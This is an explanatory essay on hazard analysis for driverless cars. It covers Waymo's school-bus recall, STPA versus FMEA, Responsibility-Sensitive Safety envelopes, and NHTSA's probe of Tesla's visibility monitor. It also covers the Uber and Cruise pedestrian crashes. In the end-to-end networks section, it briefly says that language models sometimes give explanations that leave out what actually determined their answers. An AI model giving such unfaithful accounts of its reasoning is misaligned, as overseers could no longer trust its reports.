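An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a folding stop sign when children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

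Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) describes the defect behind incidents like this. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no trouble around school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, some cars that were yielding to a school bus determined that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

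Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating an increase in cars passing school buses. All affected cars had new software by 17 November. In December, the company decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The report doesn't mention any of the cars registering a fault. It states that the sensors for detecting vulnerable road users and avoiding collisions were "fully functional" while the cars passed the buses, and the field for any warning that could occur is blank. The blank field is weak evidence, since Waymo also left it blank in the other two reports. But the cars were carrying out the plans their software had calculated, so an ordinary check for broken parts or missing data would have had nothing to detect. Waymo found the first event through field monitoring.

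The recalled behaviour resulted from two errors. The cars wrongly judged that they were blocking a vehicle, and the software gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped. Waymo's remedy reversed this priority. The flawed priority had probably existed before August, but did no harm until the new prediction method made the wrong judgement more common. In this respect it resembles a latent fault, though ISO 26262 uses that term only for hardware.

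Ordinary test driving could easily have missed the problem. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, or 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the completed update. Twelve citations in that distance is about one per 1.3 million miles. Not every violation leads to a citation, but even if violations were five times as common as citations, 100,000 miles of test driving would probably have included none. Tests with a stopped school bus would have been far more likely to reveal the problem.

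### STPA: starting from unsafe actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that suits such cases because it doesn't require anything to be broken. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent, such as a car hitting a child.
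2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Identify the scenarios that could cause them.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context is essential, because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. The handbook's example is the automatic wheel brake of an aircraft, and the same four types apply to a car:

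| Type | Aircraft brake | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the action is unsafe | It doesn't brake after landing | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian in its path |
| Providing the action is unsafe | It brakes during a normal takeoff | The car brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind |
| The timing or order is wrong | It brakes too late after touchdown | The car brakes for a pedestrian only when she is too close |
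| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed enough | The car releases its brakes while a school bus's stop arm is still out |

The last example in the table describes what the Waymo cars did. To find the causes of this behavior, engineers identify the information the planner needs. The planner has to keep the car stopped until the bus turns off its signals, so its process model, the controller's internal picture of the situation, must include the state of those signals. The process model depends on feedback from the cameras. In Atlanta, the car approached from the right of the bus and the stop arm was on the left, so the cameras may have had a poor view of the arm at first.

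The slides in Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, list the places where such a control loop can go wrong. Applied to the school bus, they give these causes, among others:

- Missing or wrong feedback: a lorry hides the stop arm, or the detector misses it.
- A wrong process model: the software detects the arm but concludes that the car is blocking the bus.
- Flawed decision making: the policy puts clearing the way above staying stopped.
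- Wrong information from another controller: a person assisting the car remotely reports that the signals are off.
- An unsafe actuator: the brakes release without a command.

This analysis covers incorrect representations of the environment, bad plans, bad policies and hardware faults together, although ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat them separately. The recalled defect involved both an incorrect process model and flawed decision making.

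Wrong information from another controller contributed to a later incident. On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The board had not yet determined the probable cause.

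Fixing the planner's priorities would not have prevented this. An additional rule could keep the car stopped if its own cameras clearly showed the stop arm, whatever the assistant answered. Leveson and Thomas point out that a controller can have good reasons to disregard a command. But the rule would also leave a car stuck whenever its detector misclassified something else as a stop arm, which is one of the situations where a remote assistant is useful.

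In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The later incidents may have had several causes, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the inquiry also seeks to identify them.

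The number of known incidents also depends on whether anyone records them. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record passing vehicles, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that none happened or that nobody recorded them.

### STPA and FMEA compared

The following table shows how a team might enter the recalled defect in each method.

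| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A function: the planner clears the way for priority vehicles | A control action: the planner releases the brakes |
| What goes wrong | The car clears the way when it should stay stopped | The car releases its brakes while the stop arm is out |
| Causes | The software wrongly predicts what the bus will do | Any weakness in the control loop, including the remote assistant |
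| Rating | Severity, occurrence and detection | None |
| Result | An action priority | A constraint: the car must stay stopped until the bus turns off its signals |

A good FMEA could also have found this defect. The handbook lists "unintended function" as a failure mode, and applying it to "clear the way" leads directly to the dangerous behaviour. With either FMEA or STPA, the team would still have had to think of school buses, which is easy once the incident has happened.

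FMEA has an advantage over STPA when a team must decide what to fix first. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA doesn't focus on reliability, failures or likelihood. A team that finds a hundred scenarios with STPA needs another method to rank them.

Published comparisons don't show whether STPA is clearly better than FMEA and fault trees. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) argues that FMEA and fault trees can't adequately deal with hazards that arise when working components interact. It applies STPA to a fully automated vehicle project at the supplier Continental and identifies 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. It judges the method effective and efficient, but these counts don't show how many of the scenarios an FMEA would also have found.

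Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. That system is close to the pedestrian detector with automatic emergency braking. It has essentially one action, braking, so a team can probably work through the contexts with either method. STPA may help more with a driverless car, which has many more actions and receives instructions from people outside the car.

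Ordinary STPA also treats a neural network as a single component. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) proposes DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for the development process and models the network layer by layer to find root causes, and demonstrates it on an emergency braking system. Including development makes sense for the school bus case because releasing software is itself a control action, and a release can be unsafe if developers change the prediction method without testing every rule that relies on its predictions. Modelling the layers seems less certain to help, because engineers often can't say what an individual layer contributes to a plan.

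### Safety envelopes and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Developers can also check a learned plan while the car is driving. Salay and colleagues suggest a safety envelope, a set of behaviours known to be safe, from which the learned component must choose. The planner can then be as complicated as developers like, because a much simpler program checks whether its plan is allowed.

The best-known rules for such a check are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. One of them sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

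d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the car in front. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The car behind accelerates at *a* for its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front, the minimum distance is

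7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 25.7 metres

If the planner proposes following at 20 metres, the check rejects the plan, even if the network predicts with certainty that the front car won't brake. The check is therefore effective against bad plans based on accurate perception. It also defines an error precisely, as a plan that doesn't keep the required distance. However, the guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed. A car that hits a wall decelerates at much more than the assumed 8 m/s².

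The check usually gets its distances and speeds from the same perception software as the planner, so it inherits that software's errors. If the real gap is 22 metres and the software reports 27, the check accepts a gap that is almost 4 metres too short. If the software overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated required distance falls to 21.7 metres. If the software misses the front car, the check cannot apply the formula. A check with its own sensor would catch some of these errors, but both sensors can still make some of the same errors.

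A safety envelope covers only the rules its developers included. For example, a check on distances could accept a plan to pass a stopped school bus slowly when no child is in the car's path, even though this breaks a law meant to protect children who suddenly run out. Developers could add a rule for school buses, but the check would then have to recognise the bus's signals, and it would be only as reliable as that recognition.

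Another approach is to train a monitor on past failures. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) predicted disengagements, in which a human has to take over from the automated system, up to seven seconds in advance. A monitor that used only sequences of planned trajectories was right 79.6% of the time. One that used camera images reached 85.1%, and one that combined trajectories, images and data on the car's movement reached 89.1%. The planned trajectories alone evidently contained less information about upcoming disengagements than the images did.

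The combined monitor found over 86% of the failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of just under 15%. In normal driving, if one stretch in 1,000 led to a disengagement, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. The monitor also learns only from situations in which someone intervened. If nobody in the training data took over when a car passed a school bus, it has no example from which to learn that such a plan is a failure.

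### End-to-end networks

All these methods assume that engineers can tell perception, prediction and planning apart. An end-to-end network doesn't have these separate parts. It takes in sensor data and directly outputs a steering command or a trajectory (the path the car should follow over the next few seconds).

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that an end-to-end network challenges the assumptions of ISO 26262. The standard expects software to consist of components that developers can build and assess separately, and an end-to-end network has no such components. Researchers may be able to find parts of the trained network with distinct functions, but these parts may not survive retraining. In some cases, an end-to-end network also needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that the standard not encourage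 end-to-end learning.

The argument is convincing for fault analysis. Waymo could trace its school bus problem to a changed prediction method and a wrong priority. If a network that outputs only a trajectory passes a school bus, engineers can't tell directly whether it failed to recognise the stop arm or recognised it and gave it too little weight. They also can't correct the list of objects and replay the scene, because the network doesn't output one. An FMEA of such a network would have a single row for the whole driving function.

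STPA works somewhat better. Its first three steps concern the car's actions, so identifying an unsafe action such as "releases the brakes while the stop arm is out" is just as useful for an end-to-end network. The fourth step is less useful because engineers can't read the network's process model, so they can't tell whether a wrong model or flawed decision making caused an error. Tests of the whole car also still work, but they only show how often it passes school buses and not the reason.

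One way developers can recover some of the missing structure is to train the network to output intermediate results, such as a list of objects, along with the trajectory. This helps only if the trajectory depends on those results. Otherwise, the network could correctly list a pedestrian and still plan a path through her. If the planner reads the list, engineers can test the dependence by deleting the pedestrian from it. If the path stays the same, the list was not a reliable guide to the plan. Restricting the planner to the list would solve this problem, but the planner would lose any information the list leaves out, and keeping that information was a reason for building the network end to end.

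A parallel rule-based stack is easier to fit into ISO 26262. It builds its own model of the road, checks the network's trajectory and replaces it with a safer one if necessary. Developers can then apply the strictest requirements to the rule-based software and make weaker safety claims for the network. The rule-based software only has to recognise dangerous plans and bring the car to a safe stop, so it doesn't have to drive well. But it usually needs learned detectors too, so it can miss the same pedestrian as the network.

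Some networks also produce a reasoning trace, a written explanation such as "the bus has its stop arm out, so the car must wait". If the car then drives off anyway, the trace suggests that the network recognised the arm and that the error came later. Reliable traces would be very useful for distinguishing perception errors from planning errors, but the explanation and the trajectory are separate outputs. Language models sometimes give explanations that leave out what determined their answers, and a driving network could do the same.

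Developers could test whether a planner's explanation accounts for its trajectory by editing the scene. If they digitally remove the stop arm from a recording of a stopped school bus, both the explanation and the trajectory should change. If only the explanation changes, it describes the scene correctly but doesn't explain the plan. A low crash rate can't replace this test, because it is weak evidence of how the planner handles such rare situations and even weaker evidence of which part of the network an engineer should fix.

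## What crash investigations show about undetected errors

Engineers need a recording and access to the network to replay a scene with the stop arm removed. After a crash, a regulator has neither unless the car saved the data and the manufacturer hands them over. Crash investigations therefore often explain less about causes than a developer's tests can, but they show which errors got past every safeguard on a real road.

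NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that drives the car while the driver supervises. The agency suspects that FSD fails to detect when its cameras have poor visibility, so the alleged defect is in a self-diagnostic monitor.

### Tesla's degradation detection

FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA describes the case in two short summaries, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). On the same day, one closed the first stage of the investigation and the other opened the second.

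The first stage of NHTSA's investigation into Tesla FSD began on 17 October 2024 with four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* explains that the agency has to take this step before it can pursue a recall.

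In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD gave no alert until immediately before the crash or did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare or airborne dust. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

In such a crash, the perception software misses the vehicle, and the monitor fails to warn the driver that the software has become unreliable. Either error alone might be harmless. If FSD tracks the vehicle despite the glare, a missing alert makes no difference, and if the alert comes early enough, the driver can brake. The most dangerous conditions are probably moderate ones, where poor visibility can hide a vehicle without triggering the alert.

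The glare or dust is a triggering condition, and the missed vehicle suggests a functional insufficiency in perception. The monitor's error is harder to classify. If Tesla specified that the monitor should recognise dust and a programming mistake prevented this, the error is a systematic fault. If the monitor worked as designed but its alarm threshold was too high, the insufficiency is in the monitor's design. If nobody thought of dust, the insufficiency is in the specification. NHTSA's documents don't show which of these applies. A monitor that never reacts to dust also resembles the welded cut-off switch, because it does no harm until something else goes wrong, but ISO 26262 uses "latent" only for hardware faults.

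### The intervals NHTSA asked for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights. In conditions that do count, the car can slow down or hand over to the driver, but it can't restore the view.

The seventh request asks Tesla to break down what happens between the first sign of poor visibility and the handover. Most of the items have a counterpart in the timing analysis for hardware faults:

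| What NHTSA asks for | Counterpart in functional safety |
|---|---|
| Time from when the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it | Detection time |
| Time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage | First part of the reaction time |
| Time from detection until the driver receives an alert | Part of the reaction time, if the driver has to respond |
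| Time from the alert until the system disengages | The driver's time to take over |
| Any braking, slowing or steering at or before disengagement | The car's own reaction |
| Conditions the system cannot recognise | What the mechanism does not cover |

In hardware, the faults in the last row would count as residual faults, as would those that trigger an alert only after the fault tolerant time interval.

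Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a dust cloud hides a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead. The car would reach the lorry in 5 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres, however, so the brakes have to come on within

(150 − 56) / 30 ≈ 3.1 seconds

If the alert takes half a second to appear and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the monitor has 1.1 seconds to recognise the dust. If the monitor takes 2 seconds, the driver starts braking 30 metres before the lorry and hits it at about 74 km/h. The monitor would still pass a test that checks only whether it eventually recognised the dust.

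The driver uses almost half of the available time in this example, and might well need more. NHTSA separately asks Tesla for its data on reaction times and its assessment of how drivers' hand position and other activities affect their ability to intervene.

The car can slow down without the driver. The eighth request is for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would show how fast the car can safely go. If fog reduced the detection distance to 60 metres, a car that responds within half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road could stop in time from about 80 km/h. But the car has to recognise the fog before it can apply such a limit.

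### Alerts that drivers may miss

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. The change could make the safety mechanism less effective even if the monitor detected fog as well as before, because a warning only works if the driver notices it. A team using FMEA-MSR would have to reconsider the monitoring rating.

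A yellow lamp usually means there is no need to stop immediately, which is the wrong message if the car can no longer detect the vehicle ahead. Tesla may have had a good reason for not using a red alert with a chime, since drivers can learn to ignore one that comes on too often.

NHTSA also asks how many alerts each car generated during the drives that ended in a crash, and one of its alert categories is "Non-Driver Facing". Such an alert would mean that the software detected the poor visibility but did not alert the driver, which in hardware terms is detection without a reaction.

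According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA lists 15 public statements about FSD and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Drivers who believe this are less likely to take over without an alert, so a hazard analysis that relies on them to brake would underestimate the risk.

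Some drivers may not be watching at all. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that drove into a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part. If the driver's account is true, a yellow alert without a chime would not have helped him.

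Tesla's cars monitor the driver with a cabin camera, but Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun may therefore both impair the forward cameras and lead the driver to put on sunglasses that disable the cabin camera's check.

### A monitor that also has to learn

NHTSA asks for the sizes of the training and test sets for two versions of the visibility monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust. Both are evidently learned components, so they can have the same kinds of gaps as the networks they monitor. If the training set contains very little dust, the monitor may treat a dusty scene as normal.

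The agency also requests each version's alarm threshold and its counts of correct and incorrect decisions. With these, engineers could calculate coverage as the share of degraded scenes that the monitor recognised:

coverage = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

This figure would not measure whether the alert came in time. Like figures for other learned monitors, it would hold only for the mix of scenes in the test set.

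NHTSA also asks whether changes made since April 2023 to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility increased the number of missed detections. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms from 5% of clear scenes to 1%, but lowers the share of degraded scenes recognised from 90% to 70%. Most drivers would notice only that there were fewer false alarms, although the monitor would miss three times as many degraded scenes.

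According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in camera images. If so, FSD would need a glare warning less. But the technique might also change the images the monitor receives, and a threshold chosen for the old images could be wrong for the new ones. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds for this reason.

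The agency is also interested in the decision to use only cameras. It has requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only perception. The title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. This is a weak claim, because an alert that came half a second earlier would have affected a crash without necessarily preventing it.

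The nine incidents are in the sample because they ended in a crash. When the monitor gives a timely warning and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report, so three out of nine does not mean 33% coverage.

Tesla's result is consistent with the old monitor having had either 90% or 50% coverage. Suppose it gave a timely warning in 900 of 1,000 dangerous encounters with fog or glare, and nine of the other 100 ended in a crash. The monitor would have failed to give a timely warning in all nine crashes, even though its coverage was 90%. If the update caught a third of the old monitor's misses and lost none of its successes, coverage would rise to about 93%. If the old coverage was only 50%, the same improvement would raise it to 67%.

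Nine crashes are also a very small sample. Even if they were a random selection of the old monitor's misses, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the update would catch would run from about 7% to 70%.

The sample may be incomplete as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. Six more recent incidents may also be related. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no reports for EA26002, and the nine crashes came from manufacturers' reports and the media. Drivers who did not crash and never learned that the cameras were impaired would have had no reason to file a complaint.

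No one can calculate a crash rate for poor visibility from these documents either. NHTSA has asked how many miles Tesla's cars drive each month in each driving mode, but that request doesn't break the miles down by weather. Without knowing how often FSD drives through fog or glare, engineers can't tell whether nine crashes are many or few.

The agency has so far concluded that the data "raise concerns", but it has not found that a defect exists. In August, it gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on driver alerts and false positives, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The request about time intervals wasn't among them, so that answer was still due on 12 August. The timeline Digital Trends published in October lists neither a recall nor a closure.

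Meanwhile, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early-access users on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather. Tesla also says that the driver monitor now works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but is less strict in the higher-speed driver profiles. NHTSA will have to establish which versions, if any, have the alleged defect.

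### Tempe, 2018: an object that kept changing class

In two older cases, investigators published much more detail about what the software did. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator on board killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

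| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar detected her, and her class became "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Her class changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Her class became "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Her class returned to "other", and the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that she was in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
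| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow down |

The car detected the pedestrian with two sensors more than five seconds before impact, so neither a check for a broken sensor nor a comparison of whether each sensor detected something would have raised an alarm. The error was in how the software interpreted the detections. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her past path, so it failed to recognise that she was moving steadily into the car's lane. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

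These are mainly insufficiencies of specification. The software apparently did what its developers designed it to do, and the triggering condition was a person with a bicycle away from a crosswalk.

The tracker could have detected an error well before the car identified the danger. A real object doesn't turn from a vehicle into a bicycle, so repeated changes of class are evidence of an error even if the software can't determine which class is right. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the woman. Braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 28 metres, plus the distance it covered while the brakes built up pressure.

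The one-second delay shows how a measure against false alarms can use up the time needed to react. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that the software would brake for nonexistent hazards. Even without the delay, the car could not have stopped in time, but immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from about 39 mph to roughly 16 mph. Uber's design would still not have braked fully, because it reserved full braking for collisions the car could avoid.

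The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. Uber had relied on her to catch the software's errors, but the software gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

### San Francisco, 2023: a collision the car misjudged

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too. It registered the collision and stopped, but then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

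The engineering firm Exponent examined the crash for a report by Quinn Emanuel (2024), a law firm hired by Cruise. Exponent found that the software had located the pedestrian inaccurately and so mistook the collision for a side impact. The car then followed its design for side impacts, which called for it to pull over and clear the road.

The car detected the collision but got its type wrong, and that error went undetected. This differs from missing a pedestrian on an apparently empty road. An FMEA-MSR row that listed only "collision detected, car responds" would have looked reassuring. The error is best described as a functional insufficiency, triggered by a person whom another car had thrown into the lane. In STPA, the result would be an unsafe control action, because the car moved off when it should have stayed still.

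The best time for a diagnosis was after the car first stopped, when it could have waited and the software no longer had to respond within fractions of a second. The software had been tracking a pedestrian just before the impact and had lost track of her position, which was a good reason to keep the car still. A camera on the left side also showed her legs. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

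The car eventually stopped dragging her because an ordinary diagnostic detected that one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software classified as a fault in the car.
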